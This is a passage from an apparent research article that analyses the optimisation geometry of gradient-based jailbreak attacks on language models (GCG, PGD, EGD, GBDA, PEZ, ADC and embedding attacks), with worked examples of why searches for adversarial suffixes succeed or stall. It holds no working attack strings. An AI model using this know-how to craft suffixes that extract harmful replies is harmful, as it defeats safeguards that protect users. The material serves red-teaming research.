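These tests matter because the linear estimate is reliable only for short moves, and a swap is a long one. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li et al., 2024) took the tokens already on the shortlist and compared the gradient's predicted ranking with the ranking by true change in loss. The agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect, so the gradient was almost no help in ranking those tokens. It may still be useful for separating the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary, since the comparison covered only tokens with favorable estimates.

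Li and colleagues trace the error to tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current token's. When they added a penalty proportional to that distance, the agreement rose to 0.285. The ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm puts all replacement tokens at the same distance from the current token, so adding this penalty changes the geometry.

Geometry thus determines which swaps GCG can test, and GCG then makes the tested swap with the lowest true loss. A misleading gradient may waste tests, but it doesn't determine the move as it does in PGD and EGD. GCG still can't test a good token in a round where that token misses the shortlist. The loss can also rise, because GCG adopts the best sampled swap even if the current suffix was better. The sampling scheme affects the outcome independently of the norm. AutoPrompt, an earlier attack, uses the same kind of shortlist but chooses one position before testing, and Zou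 and colleagues found GCG far stronger for the same number of tests.

Signed gradient descent appears in an attack on embeddings by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*. Writing *h* for the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding *e*, their update is

$$e\leftarrow e-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$$

The signed update moves every coordinate by α, however small its gradient. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, momentum, Adam, and gradient descent with a normalized step length, and found signed gradients the most stable. Their attack doesn't convert the embeddings back to tokens, since anyone who runs an open model can feed it embeddings directly.

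Unlike the Euclidean norm, the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm depends on the choice of axes. If the embedding space were rotated and the next layer adjusted to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. Gradient descent would follow the rotated version of its old path, but signed gradient descent would generally take a different one. The geometry of signed gradient descent therefore depends partly on the arbitrary coordinates in which the model stores its embeddings.

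### Steps on weights and steps on embeddings

Moving weights and moving embeddings are different even when both methods use straight-line distance. Let *E* be the embedding table, with one row per token. The mixed embedding is then *E*<sup>⊤</sup>π, and the gradient with respect to the weights is *g* = *Eh*. Before projection, a Euclidean step on the weights changes them by −η*Eh*, so the embedding moves by

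$$\Delta e=-\eta\,E^\top E\,h$$

A Euclidean step on the embedding itself would be −η*h*. The two directions agree for every *h* only if *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*E* is a multiple of the identity matrix. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined the embedding tables of six open models and found that the embeddings share a large mean direction, so *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*E* is not a multiple of the identity in these models. In GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the mean vector has a length of about 22, roughly 100 times its length in the other five.

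On the simplex, though, the shared mean cancels, because moving weight from one token to another adds the mean once and subtracts it once. With the projection included, the matrix for a small step inside the simplex is *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*CE*, which is *V* times the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The two directions still differ if the embeddings vary more in some directions than in others.

The entropic flow replaces this matrix with *E*<sup>⊤</sup>*JE*, the covariance of the token embeddings under π. An entropic step can therefore move the embedding only along directions in which the currently probable tokens differ. A Euclidean step gives all tokens equal influence, including those with almost no probability.

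In the toy example, *h* is (1, 0.5), so the steepest direction for the embedding lowers both coordinates, the first twice as fast as the second. The Euclidean flow on the weights moves the embedding at the rate (−2, 0), the entropic flow at (−0.6, 0.3) and the logit flow at (−0.216, 0.162). The entropic and logit flows raise the second coordinate because they shift much of *red*'s weight to *green*. This rise alone would increase the loss, but the fall in the first coordinate reduces the loss by more.

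The allowed sets differ too. A mixture of the three toy tokens always lies in the triangle formed by their embeddings, while an attack on embeddings can move outside it. Comparing PGD with Schwinn and colleagues' attack therefore changes both the allowed set and the geometry.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) proposes PEZ, which updates continuous embeddings but returns real tokens. Some earlier methods replaced the embedding with that of the nearest token after every step and continued from there. If the nearest other token is far away, this undoes each step and the search stalls. PEZ instead keeps the continuous embedding between steps. In each step, it finds the nearest token, computes the gradient at that token's embedding and applies it to the continuous embedding.

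Suppose the search starts at *red*, whose embedding is (2, 0), with a gradient of (1, 0.5) and a step size of 0.4. The first step reaches (1.6, −0.2), which is still closest to *red*, so the earlier methods return to (2, 0) and repeat the same step forever. PEZ instead continues from (1.6, −0.2) to (1.2, −0.4) and then to (0.8, −0.6), which is closer to *blue*, at (0, 0), than to *red*. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent that takes its gradients only at real tokens.

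Rounding to the nearest token embedding can give a different token from choosing the most probable one. For example, the distribution (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has the embedding (0.8, 0.7), which is nearest to *blue*, the least probable token, although *red* is the most probable. Rounding can also make an attack fail. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), replacing an optimized embedding with its nearest tokens consistently made it ineffective.

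### What Adam does to the geometry

Like PGD and EGD, GBDA uses Adam, and Wen and colleagues use a close relative, AdamW, to run PEZ on images. Adam replaces each gradient entry with

$$\frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\epsilon}$$

where m̂<sub>j</sub> is a running average of that entry, v̂<sub>j</sub> is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step the two averages are simply *g*<sub>j</sub> and *g*<sub>j</sub>², so the ratio is the sign of *g*<sub>j</sub>. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) explains that with averaging switched off, every Adam step is a signed gradient step, which is steepest descent in the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm.

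With averaging on, Adam no longer has one fixed norm. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that Adam's convergence depends on how smooth the loss is under the best weighting of the coordinates, and that Adam adapts to this weighting without being given it in advance. Signed gradient descent depends instead on smoothness in the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> norm. The two smoothness measures can differ by a factor of up to the number of coordinates.

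PGD with Adam uses two measures of distance in one step. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, as if distance counted for more along some coordinates than others. The projection then finds the closest point of the simplex in Euclidean distance, which treats all coordinates equally. In general, no single mirror map produces both operations.

Adam also breaks a symmetry of pure PGD and EGD. Adding the same number to every gradient entry doesn't change their updates, which is why the toy gradient (2, 1, 0) could be replaced with (1, 0, −1). With Adam, the two gradients give different results, because its first step turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0) but leaves (1, 0, −1) unchanged. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with a step size of 0.5, EGD then moves to about (0.56, 0.28, 0.15) for the first gradient and (0.44, 0.36, 0.20) for the second.

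A large shared component makes this worse. Suppose we add (10, 0) to all three toy embeddings and the rest of the network compensates, so the model is unchanged. The gradient becomes (12, 11, 10), and Adam reduces it to (1, 1, 1). If the gradient stays fixed, PGD and EGD with Adam hardly move, while the pure updates still go to *blue*. Gradients in real attacks vary from step to step, so the cancellation would rarely be this complete. But *Kronecker Embeddings* reports large mean embeddings, so it is worth checking how much of each gradient is common to all tokens.

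The example also shows that the exclusion of Adam from EGD's convergence theorem matters, since here the Adam version stays close to a point that is not critical. Biswas and colleagues also exclude models with non-smooth activation functions such as ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

Adam affects GBDA differently, because adding the same amount to every entry of *g* leaves the logit gradient *Jg* unchanged, so the shared component does no harm. In the toy example, *Jg* is (0.30, −0.15, −0.15), and Adam's first step moves all three logits by the same distance. Adam divides each entry by its typical size, which removes much of the extra factor π<sub>j</sub> that separates the logit flow from the entropic one. GBDA as Guo and colleagues run it is therefore probably closer to the entropic geometry than the formula −*J*²*g* suggests.

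The table gives each method's distance before any rescaling by Adam.

| Method | Variable moved | Implied distance | Exact zeros among the token weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Token weights | Straight-line | Yes |
| EGD | Token weights | KL divergence | No |
| GBDA, Soft-GCG | Logits | Straight-line between logits | No |
| GCG | Whole tokens | ℓ<sub>1</sub> for the shortlist, then the true loss decides | Yes, all but one at each position |
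| Signed gradient on embeddings | Embeddings | ℓ<sub>∞</sub> between embeddings | Has no token weights |
| PEZ | Embeddings | Straight-line between embeddings, for steps and rounding | Has no token weights, but tests only real tokens |

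## If many prompts would work, which one does each geometry find?

Geometry can influence which prompt a search finds only if more than one would work. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have unintelligible counterparts that produce similar behavior. Relaxed prompts give the search even more options. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) trained continuous prompts, which are freely adjustable embeddings, to perform a task while staying close to a text chosen in advance. On average, these prompts performed only about 1.5% worse than unconstrained ones, and the gap was about the same whether the text described the task or was unrelated to it.

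Working prompts are scattered, however, rather than grouped in one broad region. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), minor edits such as changing a few tokens or leaving out punctuation broke optimized gibberish prompts in up to 97% of cases. There are therefore many separate prompts to find, and the one a search reaches may depend on how it measures distance. This dependence is known exactly for a simplified version of the problem.

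### The nearest solution in the search's own distance

Gunasekar and colleagues analyze linear models with more unknowns than data points, trained on a loss that is zero at exactly one finite prediction, such as the squared error. For one position of a prompt, the unknowns are the token weights. Each data point gives every token a score and sets a target for the average score under π. With fewer targets than tokens, infinitely many distributions can have zero loss. If mirror descent reaches zero loss, it ends at

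$$\pi_\infty=\arg\min_{q:\,\mathcal{L}(q)=0} D_\Phi(q,\pi_0)$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting distribution. This is the zero-loss point closest to the start, in the Bregman divergence of the search's own mirror map. The step sizes don't affect the result as long as they bring the loss to zero.

The proof tracks how the mirrored coordinates ∇Φ(π) change during the search. The gradient of a loss of this kind is a weighted sum of the same few score lists, one per data point. Mirror descent subtracts multiples of the gradient from the mirrored coordinates, so their total change is also a weighted sum of those lists, however many steps the search takes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, completes the argument with an optimality condition. At the end point, the gradient of the divergence from the start equals this total change. A move within the zero-loss set doesn't change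 any average score, so it is perpendicular to every score list and doesn't change the divergence to first order. Since the divergence is convex in *q*, the end point minimizes it over the zero-loss set.

Gunasekar and colleagues extend the theorem to equality constraints, including the requirement that the weights sum to one. Under this constraint and from a uniform start, the entropic update ends at the zero-loss distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one. If no weight reaches zero on the way, the Euclidean update ends at the zero-loss distribution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also spread out.

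*Entropic Mirror Descent for Linear Systems* (Malitsky and Posch, 2025) describes how the entropic update can lead to sparse solutions when the unknowns are non-negative and their sum is free. If the search starts near zero, a multiple of the sum of the unknowns dominates the divergence from the start, and a small sum tends to mean few nonzero entries. Token weights, however, always sum to one, so this term is the same for every token distribution and doesn't favor sparse ones.

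### Two solutions from one start

Suppose *red*, *green* and *blue* have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between their weighted average score and 0.1. The search starts with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which give an average of −0.5. Every gradient is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1).

The Euclidean update can therefore only move weight between *red* and *blue*. Moving 0.3 raises the average by 0.6, so the search ends at (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The entropic update divides the weight of *red* by a factor *t*, multiplies the weight of *blue* by *t*, and then rescales. The average reaches 0.1 when 3*t*² − *t* − 22 = 0, so *t* is about 2.88 and the search ends at about (0.262, 0.377, 0.362).

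With small steps, gradient descent on softmax logits ends at a third point. GBDA uses this geometry but adds noise and the Adam optimizer. All three points have a relaxed loss of zero.

| Update | End point | ½ squared distance from start | KL divergence from start | Rounds to | Squared error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.300, 0.300, 0.400) | 0.090 | 0.347 | *blue* | 0.81 |
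| Entropic | (0.262, 0.377, 0.362) | 0.094 | 0.334 | *green* | 0.01 |
| Softmax logits | (0.203, 0.495, 0.303) | 0.118 | 0.363 | *green* | 0.01 |

The Euclidean and entropic end points are each better than the other under their own measure, but only by about 4 or 5%. That difference is enough to change the token, which changes the error after rounding by a factor of 81.

A different start can reverse the advantage. From (0.316, 0.368, 0.316), the Euclidean search ends at (0.266, 0.368, 0.366) and rounds to *green*, while the entropic search ends at about (0.267, 0.365, 0.367) and rounds to *blue*. In this example, the Euclidean search alone rounds to *green* from less than 0.1% of the triangle, compared with about 8% for the entropic search alone. The entropic update favors the middle token here, and that token happens to be nearly right, so the imbalance isn't evidence for EGD in general.

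From a uniform start, both searches round to *blue*, the worse choice. The Euclidean end point is (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) and the entropic one is about (0.285, 0.331, 0.385). The two searches pick the same token for any single target of this kind because both updates rank the tokens by score. They put the most weight on the highest-scoring token if the average has to rise, or on the lowest-scoring one if it has to fall. With several targets, the two searches may combine the score lists in different proportions, so their top tokens can differ again.

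The theorem covers equality constraints but not the rule that weights can't be negative, and this gap matters for PGD. For example, if the Euclidean search takes a first step of size 1 from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it overshoots and the projection returns (0, 0, 1). A second step of size 0.25 then lands on (0.45, 0, 0.55), which also has zero loss but is farther from the start than (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). When the projection sets *green* to zero, the search loses the information about *green*'s starting weight. The entropic search keeps that information because its weights never reach zero. After the same two steps, it still converges to its end point in the table, provided that later steps bring the loss to zero.

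### What carries over to a language model

A language model is not linear in the token weights, so its gradients are not combinations of a few fixed score lists. But part of the argument still applies. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that the closest-solution result for gradient descent also covers convex losses that depend on the unknowns only through a linear transformation. A relaxed prompt passes through such a transformation because the model receives only the mixed embedding at each position.

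Every gradient with respect to the weights at a position has the form *Eh*, where *E* is the embedding table and *h* is the gradient with respect to the mixed embedding. Let *H* be the sum of all these *h*, each multiplied by its step size. After any number of entropic steps, the weights are

$$\pi_j\propto \pi_{0,j}\,e^{-e(j)^\top H}$$

The proof above then applies, with the coordinates of the embeddings as the score lists, and it doesn't require a convex loss. At every step, EGD without Adam is at the distribution closest to the start in KL divergence among all those with the same mixed embedding. PGD without Adam and without its own second projection is at the one closest in straight-line distance, until a weight reaches zero. There are tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand embedding dimensions, so many distributions can share one mixed embedding, and each method selects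 one of them.

The argument doesn't determine which mixed embedding the search reaches, because *H* depends on the whole path through a non-linear model. If every position starts from equal weights, both geometries rank the tokens by −*e*(*j*)·*H*, so their top tokens can differ only if their accumulated gradients differ. If the starting weights are unequal, the top tokens can differ even when *H* is the same.

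Another difficulty is that the target loss never reaches zero, because a language model never gives any reply a probability of exactly 1. On the simplex, the loss still has a positive minimum. If only one relaxed prompt attains that minimum, every search that reaches the minimum ends at that prompt, whatever the geometry. In practice, searches end at different local minima or stop early, and the theorem covers neither case.

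Attackers also don't need to reach the minimum loss, because any prompt that gets the harmful reply is good enough. In this respect an attack resembles training with the hinge loss, which is zero for every prediction beyond a threshold. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three unknowns. Starting from (−1, −2, −3), gradient descent stops at (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3. Both solutions have zero loss. The geometry and starting point are the same in both runs, so the step size alone determines which solution gradient descent finds in this example.

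Stopping early weakens the preference for nearby solutions without removing it, at least for smooth convex losses. Paik and colleagues show that after *T* gradient descent steps of a suitable size η, the point θ<sub>T</sub> satisfies

$$f(\theta_T)+\frac{\lambda}{4}\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2\;\le\;\min_z\left\{f(z)+\lambda\|z-\theta_0\|^2\right\},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\eta T}$$

where *f* is the loss. A short run thus behaves roughly as if the search paid a penalty for distance, and the penalty shrinks as the run continues. Even in the limit, the guarantee is looser when the set of solutions is not flat. Gradient descent may then end up to twice as far from its start as the nearest solution.

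### Momentum, Adam and finite steps

Practical optimizers also modify the update itself, for example by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Gunasekar and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding it. The theorem still holds with momentum in the mirrored coordinates if the search starts at the minimum of the mirror map, but it can fail with momentum in the original variables. They prove that, with the entropic mirror map and a single data point, using momentum in the original variables in the first step alone can lead the search to a different solution.

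Adding the same number to every gradient entry changes Adam's updates, which can change the outcome of the worked example. Suppose every score and the target increase by 1, making the scores 0, 1 and 2 and the target 1.1. The pure updates still end at the same points, but Adam now pushes *green* and *blue* equally and *red* not at all. If the searches with Adam converge without a weight reaching zero, the Euclidean one ends at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the entropic one at (0.12, 0.66, 0.22), so both round to *green*. With the original scores, Adam treats *red* and *blue* symmetrically and the two geometries still disagree. Whether PGD and EGD disagree may therefore depend on how Adam interacts with the gradient rather than on the mirror map.

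The theorem holds for natural gradient descent only as the step size goes to zero. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that after almost any finite first step in their entropic example, the search moves toward a different solution. Methods that get their geometry from a change of variables have a similar limitation. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) shows that gradient descent on these networks follows a perturbed mirror descent, and the perturbation vanishes only as the step size goes to zero.

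In an example with the ℓ<sub>4/3</sub> norm, Gunasekar and colleagues find that steepest descent ends at a point that depends on the step size and, even as the steps shrink to zero, is not the closest solution in that norm. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm, can also miss the solution with the smallest ℓ<sub>1</sub> norm. GCG builds its shortlist from the ℓ<sub>1</sub> geometry, but that is no reason to expect it to find the working suffix that needs the fewest swaps.

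### Results for non-linear models and classification

*Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, 2019) extends the theorem approximately to non-linear models. The search must start close to a zero-loss point, in a region where the loss's tangent approximations, evaluated at that point, lie below the loss. The model's first and second derivatives must be bounded in that region, and the steps must be small. If the start is within a small divergence ε of the zero-loss set, the search ends at a point whose divergence from the solution closest to the start is much smaller than ε.

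They tested the prediction by training image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from several starts with several mirror maps, then measuring all the pairwise divergences between starts and solutions. In every case, the solution reached from a given start with a given mirror map was closer to that start, in that map's divergence, than any solution reached with another map or from another start. This is good evidence that the effect also holds for non-linear models, although the comparison covers only the solutions that the runs found.

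Azizan and colleagues argue that in a very large network, a random start is almost always close to a solution, because the network has far more parameters than data points. This argument is harder to apply to prompts. Network parameters can take any value. A relaxed prompt also has many weights, but they must stay on the simplex, and a typical start gives the target reply a tiny probability.

Classification theory covers losses that approach zero without reaching it, as the target loss might if its inputs were unbounded. The unknowns then grow without limit, so the theorems describe the direction in which they grow. Gradient descent on a linear model approaches the direction with the largest margin, which keeps the nearest data point as far as possible from the decision boundary. Sun and colleagues prove the corresponding result for mirror maps that scale by a fixed power when their input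 is scaled, with the margin measured in the mirror map's geometry. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion, 2024) covers a wider class of mirror maps in the limit of small steps, and shows that only the map's shape far from the origin matters. Both results require a mirror map defined on the whole space and unknowns that can grow without limit. Negative entropy is not defined on the whole space, and token weights are bounded. GBDA's logits can grow without limit, but the results also assume a linear model, and a language model is not linear in its logits.

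Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Different mirror maps can lead to the same final direction, but some take exponentially longer than others. So even if two geometries lead to the same result in the limit, their results may be far apart after the few hundred steps of a typical attack.

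### Do different searches find different suffixes?

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports the closest measurement for real attacks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a small number of active features from a large set. Saiyed and colleagues study these networks mainly as a defense, but they also recorded which features are activated most by adversarial suffixes from GCG and from BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix by beam search without gradients. To compare two texts, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either.

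Suffixes optimized on different models had an average overlap of 0.36 with one another but only 0.09 with random text. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features. If that were true across optimizers, geometry might change a suffix's tokens but hardly change its effect on the model. *Talking Nonsense* offers similar evidence, since its optimized prompts form clusters in the model's internal representations, separate from natural language.

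But the random texts overlapped with one another almost as much, at 0.33. The low figure of 0.09 therefore shows that suffixes and random texts activate different features, but not that suffixes are unusually alike. The results for each model make this clearer:

| Attack and model | Suffixes with each other | Random texts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GCG, Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.28 |
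| GCG, Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| BEAST, Gemma 9B | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| BEAST, Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| BEAST, Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Llama is the only model on which suffixes resemble one another clearly more than random texts do. Saiyed and colleagues also compare each suffix only with others from the same optimizer, GCG or BEAST, so they never measure the overlap between the two. Their study is therefore at most weak evidence against large differences between geometries.

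A direct test would run PGD and EGD from the same starts on the same model and count how many tokens their suffixes share, position by position. Two runs of the same attack from different random starts may also share few tokens, so the overlap between attacks means little without that baseline. To check the mechanism, the test could also use the method of Azizan and colleagues, measuring how far each final relaxed prompt lies from its start under both divergences. This would show whether each attack's prompt is the closer of the two under that attack's own divergence. Nobody seems to have published either measurement for adversarial prompts yet.

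## Can one geometry stall where another keeps moving?

Attacks usually stop after a few hundred steps, so a search can miss a prompt that it would have reached with more steps. The entropic update can fail this way whenever a useful token has almost no weight. It multiplies each weight by a factor, so such a token gains almost nothing in one step, however low its gradient entry. *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (Chen, Li and So, 2026) proves that mirror descent can stay near a bad point for any number of steps fixed in advance, even when the loss is linear.

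### Points where the entropic update stops too soon

A token distribution is stationary if no small shift of weight lowers the loss to first order. On the simplex, this requires that all tokens with positive weight have the same gradient entry and that no token with zero weight has a lower one. The entropic update can stop when only the condition on positive weights holds. It multiplies each weight by a factor, so a token with zero weight stays at zero even if adding it would lower the loss. Chen and colleagues call a point where this happens a spurious stationary point.

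A search that starts with positive weights never lands exactly on such a point, but it can come close and slow down. This happens because the gradient of the negative entropy falls to minus infinity as a weight goes to zero. An entropic step changes the logarithm of a weight by a set amount, so a tiny weight changes only by a tiny amount. The gradient of half the squared length stays finite at the edges of the simplex, so the Euclidean update has no spurious stationary points.

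At a corner, only one token has positive weight, so the condition on positive weights holds automatically and every corner that isn't stationary is spurious. Chen and colleagues prove this for any set described by linear equations and non-negative unknowns, which includes a relaxed prompt with one simplex per position. The corners of that set are the real prompts. A real prompt is stationary only if no single-token swap offers a gain under the gradient estimate that GCG uses for its shortlist. Each position has tens of thousands of alternatives, so few real prompts are likely to meet this condition. Nearly all of them are then spurious stationary points for the entropic search, yet the attack has to return a real prompt.

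### Why a small residual proves little

Convergence proofs for mirror descent, and some stopping rules, track how far the search moves in one step. The Bregman residual measures this in the search's own divergence:

$$R(\pi)=D_\Phi(\pi^{+},\pi)$$

where π<sup>+</sup> is the distribution after the next step. The residual is zero at a stationary point, but it also goes to zero near a spurious one. Chen and colleagues show that a vanishing residual near the boundary guarantees only that no improvement is possible while the zero weights stay at zero.

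Their simplest example has two unknowns that sum to one, and the loss is the negative of one of them. In the toy vocabulary, this corresponds to a gradient entry of 0 for *red* and −1 for *blue*, so the best distribution puts all its weight on *blue*. If *blue* starts with a weight of one in a million and the step size is 0.1, the first entropic step has a residual of about 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, compared with 0.0025 for the Euclidean step. A rule that stops the search when the residual falls below 10<sup>−8</sup> would end the entropic run after that step, with the loss still almost 1 above its minimum.

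A better check uses the gradient, which the attack has already computed. It takes the average of the gradient entries, weighted by the current weights, and subtracts the lowest entry. The difference is zero only at a stationary point. Here it is 0.999999, so the current point is not stationary.

### Ten steps, 138 steps or five million

The same example shows how long each geometry takes to bring *blue* from one in a million to one half.

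The Euclidean update adds 0.1 to *blue*. The projection then subtracts 0.05 from both tokens to restore the sum, so *blue* gains 0.05 per step and needs about 0.5/0.05 = 10 steps.

The entropic update multiplies *blue* by *e*<sup>0.1</sup> and *red* by 1, then rescales both by the same factor, so the ratio of *blue* to *red* grows by about 10.5% per step. The ratio starts at about one in a million and reaches 1 after ln(999,999)/0.1, or about 138 steps.

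For plain gradient descent on softmax logits, let *p* be the weight of *blue* and *u* its logit minus that of *red*. The gradient is −*p*(1 − *p*) for *blue*'s logit and *p*(1 − *p*) for *red*'s, so each step raises *u* by 2η*p*(1 − *p*). These changes are small enough to treat as continuous. Since 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) equals 2 + *e*<sup>*u*</sup> + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>, the number of steps from *u*<sub>0</sub> to 0 is

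$$n\approx\frac{1}{2\eta}\int_{u_0}^{0}\left(2+e^{u}+e^{-u}\right)du=\frac{|u_0|+\sinh|u_0|}{\eta}$$

With *u*<sub>0</sub> at about −13.8, the hyperbolic sine is about 500,000 and *n* is about five million steps. Half of those steps raise the weight from one in a million to two in a million.

| Starting weight of *blue* | Euclidean | Entropic | Softmax logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 46 | 540 |
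| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 92 | 50,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 138 | 5 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 | 276 | 5 trillion |

The Euclidean delay hardly depends on the starting weight. As the starting weight shrinks, the entropic delay grows logarithmically and the logit delay grows in inverse proportion to the weight.

Chen and colleagues keep the entropic search near the *red* corner for *K* steps by first choosing *K*, then choosing a start whose weight for *blue* shrinks like *e*<sup>−η*K*</sup>. This doesn't contradict the convergence guarantees for convex losses, because those depend on the starting point. For smooth convex losses, the error after *K* steps is at most the divergence of the solution from the start, divided by η*K*. Here the divergence is 13.8, so the bound is 138/*K*. The error can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative for the first 138 steps. The much better entropic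 bound given earlier assumed a start with equal weights on all tokens.

### Getting stuck from an ordinary start

In the linear example, the search stalls only because it starts next to a bad corner. With a non-convex loss, the search can also move next to one on its own. Chen and colleagues construct a loss with two unknowns, each between 0 and 1. The gradient always pushes the first unknown down. It pushes the second down while the first is above a small threshold and up once the first falls below it. The minimum is at (0, 1), and the search starts at (1, 0.1), far from the spurious stationary point at (0, 0).

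With a threshold of 0.01, mirror descent takes both unknowns toward zero and is still near (0, 0) after 5,000 steps. The Euclidean search reaches the minimum in fewer than 50 steps. Its second unknown also drops at first but recovers within a few steps once the gradient changes direction. Chen and colleagues can make mirror descent stall for as long as they like by lowering the threshold.

This example uses the Burg entropy, −Σ ln *x*<sub>j</sub>, as its mirror map, whereas EGD uses negative entropy. The second derivative of the Burg entropy is 1/*x*<sub>j</sub>², so for small steps *x*<sub>j</sub> moves at a speed proportional to its square. Under negative entropy, the speed is proportional to *x*<sub>j</sub> itself. Repeating the calculation with negative entropy, from the same start and with the paper's step size of 0.5, gives roughly 300 steps to the minimum, which is several times slower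 than the Euclidean search but not a permanent stall. Plain gradient descent on softmax logits, with small steps, also moves a small weight at a speed proportional to its square, so the example is a better warning about that method than about EGD.

### ADC's argument against softmax

In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) rejected softmax logits for a closely related reason. Their attack, ADC, keeps fewer tokens at each position as the loss falls, so most weights are soon zero. Under softmax, the gradient for each logit scales with the token's weight, so a discarded token gets almost no gradient, even if changes at other positions have made it useful. Hu and colleagues concluded that such tokens rarely return.

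ADC therefore takes its gradient steps on the weights themselves, then sets all but the largest entries to zero and rescales the rest. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a true projection, since it doesn't find the closest allowed point. A discarded token still receives its full gradient entry at the next step, so it can return immediately if that step puts it among the entries ADC keeps. Large steps with momentum make this easier.

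Hu and colleagues describe softmax leaving the search stuck at a spurious stationary point, which they call a local minimum. At a true local minimum, no small step in any geometry lowers the loss. But if a discarded token has a lower gradient entry than the tokens in use, a small Euclidean step toward it lowers the loss.

Their case against softmax is a derivation, which ADC's success rates can't confirm because ADC also differs from earlier logit attacks in its optimizer, its sparsity rule and its use of several starts. The optimizer matters because momentum multiplies a steady gradient by a constant, which preserves the inverse dependence on the weight, while Adam rescales every entry of the gradient. In the two-token example, Adam moves each logit by about the full step size of 0.1, however small the gradient. The gap between the logits then closes by about 0.2 per step, and *blue* reaches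 one half within about 70 steps instead of five million.

Adam helps less if a token loses its weight during the run. Adam's running average of squared gradients still includes the large values from before the loss, and dividing by the square root of that average keeps the new updates small. With Adam's default settings, an old gradient's contribution to the average takes about 700 steps to halve, which is longer than many attacks run.

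Some methods still use logits, such as Soft-GCG by Cakar and colleagues, and their Gumbel noise does little to help low-weight tokens. The probability that a token has the largest noisy logit equals its weight, so a token with a weight of one in a million is selected, on average, once in a million draws.

Slow movement of low-weight tokens can even be useful when the starting weights carry information. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) runs gradient descent on logits to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. It starts from the logits the model produced, so a tiny weight means that the model assigned the token a low probability. In an attack with a random start, a small weight doesn't indicate whether the token is useful.

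### What the EGD convergence theorem establishes

Biswas and colleagues' theorem that EGD converges to a critical point requires the objective to be smooth, meaning that its gradient is Lipschitz (it changes at most in proportion to the distance moved). If their theorem held as stated, EGD could stall for a while but not end at a spurious stationary point. In the proof, they rewrite the update as a case of the forward-backward algorithm, a general method for minimizing the sum of two functions, and cite a convergence result for that algorithm.

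The cited result, from *An inertial forward-backward algorithm* (Boţ, Csetnek and László, 2014), doesn't cover negative entropy. It requires a mirror map that is finite on the whole space and has a Lipschitz gradient, but negative entropy is undefined for negative weights and its gradient diverges at zero.

Boţ and colleagues need this requirement to prove that each point is close to critical if the last step was short. Their bound uses the change in the mirror map's gradient divided by the step size, and the Lipschitz condition makes that change small whenever the step is short. In the two-token example, the first entropic step moves *blue* by only about 10<sup>−7</sup> but changes the logarithm of its weight by 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the step size gives 1, so the bound does not show that the point is nearly critical, even though the step was short.

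The EGD theorem has smaller problems too. It requires only that step sizes be small, while Boţ and colleagues require them to stay above some positive minimum. If the steps in the example start at 0.1 and halve each time, they add up to 0.2, so *blue* never rises above 1.22 in a million and the search converges to a point that isn't critical. The experiments avoid this by using a constant step size. The theorem also describes the limit as a point of zero gradient, which is wrong on a simplex. This error doesn't come from Boţ and colleagues, whose definition of a critical point takes the constraints into account.

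Biswas and colleagues mention that the smoothness assumption excludes ReLU models, but it also excludes the loss they minimize. That loss contains an entropy term, whose gradient diverges as a weight goes to zero, and a term equal to minus the logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which has a kink wherever the two largest weights are equal. Neither term has a Lipschitz gradient over the whole simplex, so the theorem would not apply to their experiments even with a smooth model and without Adam.

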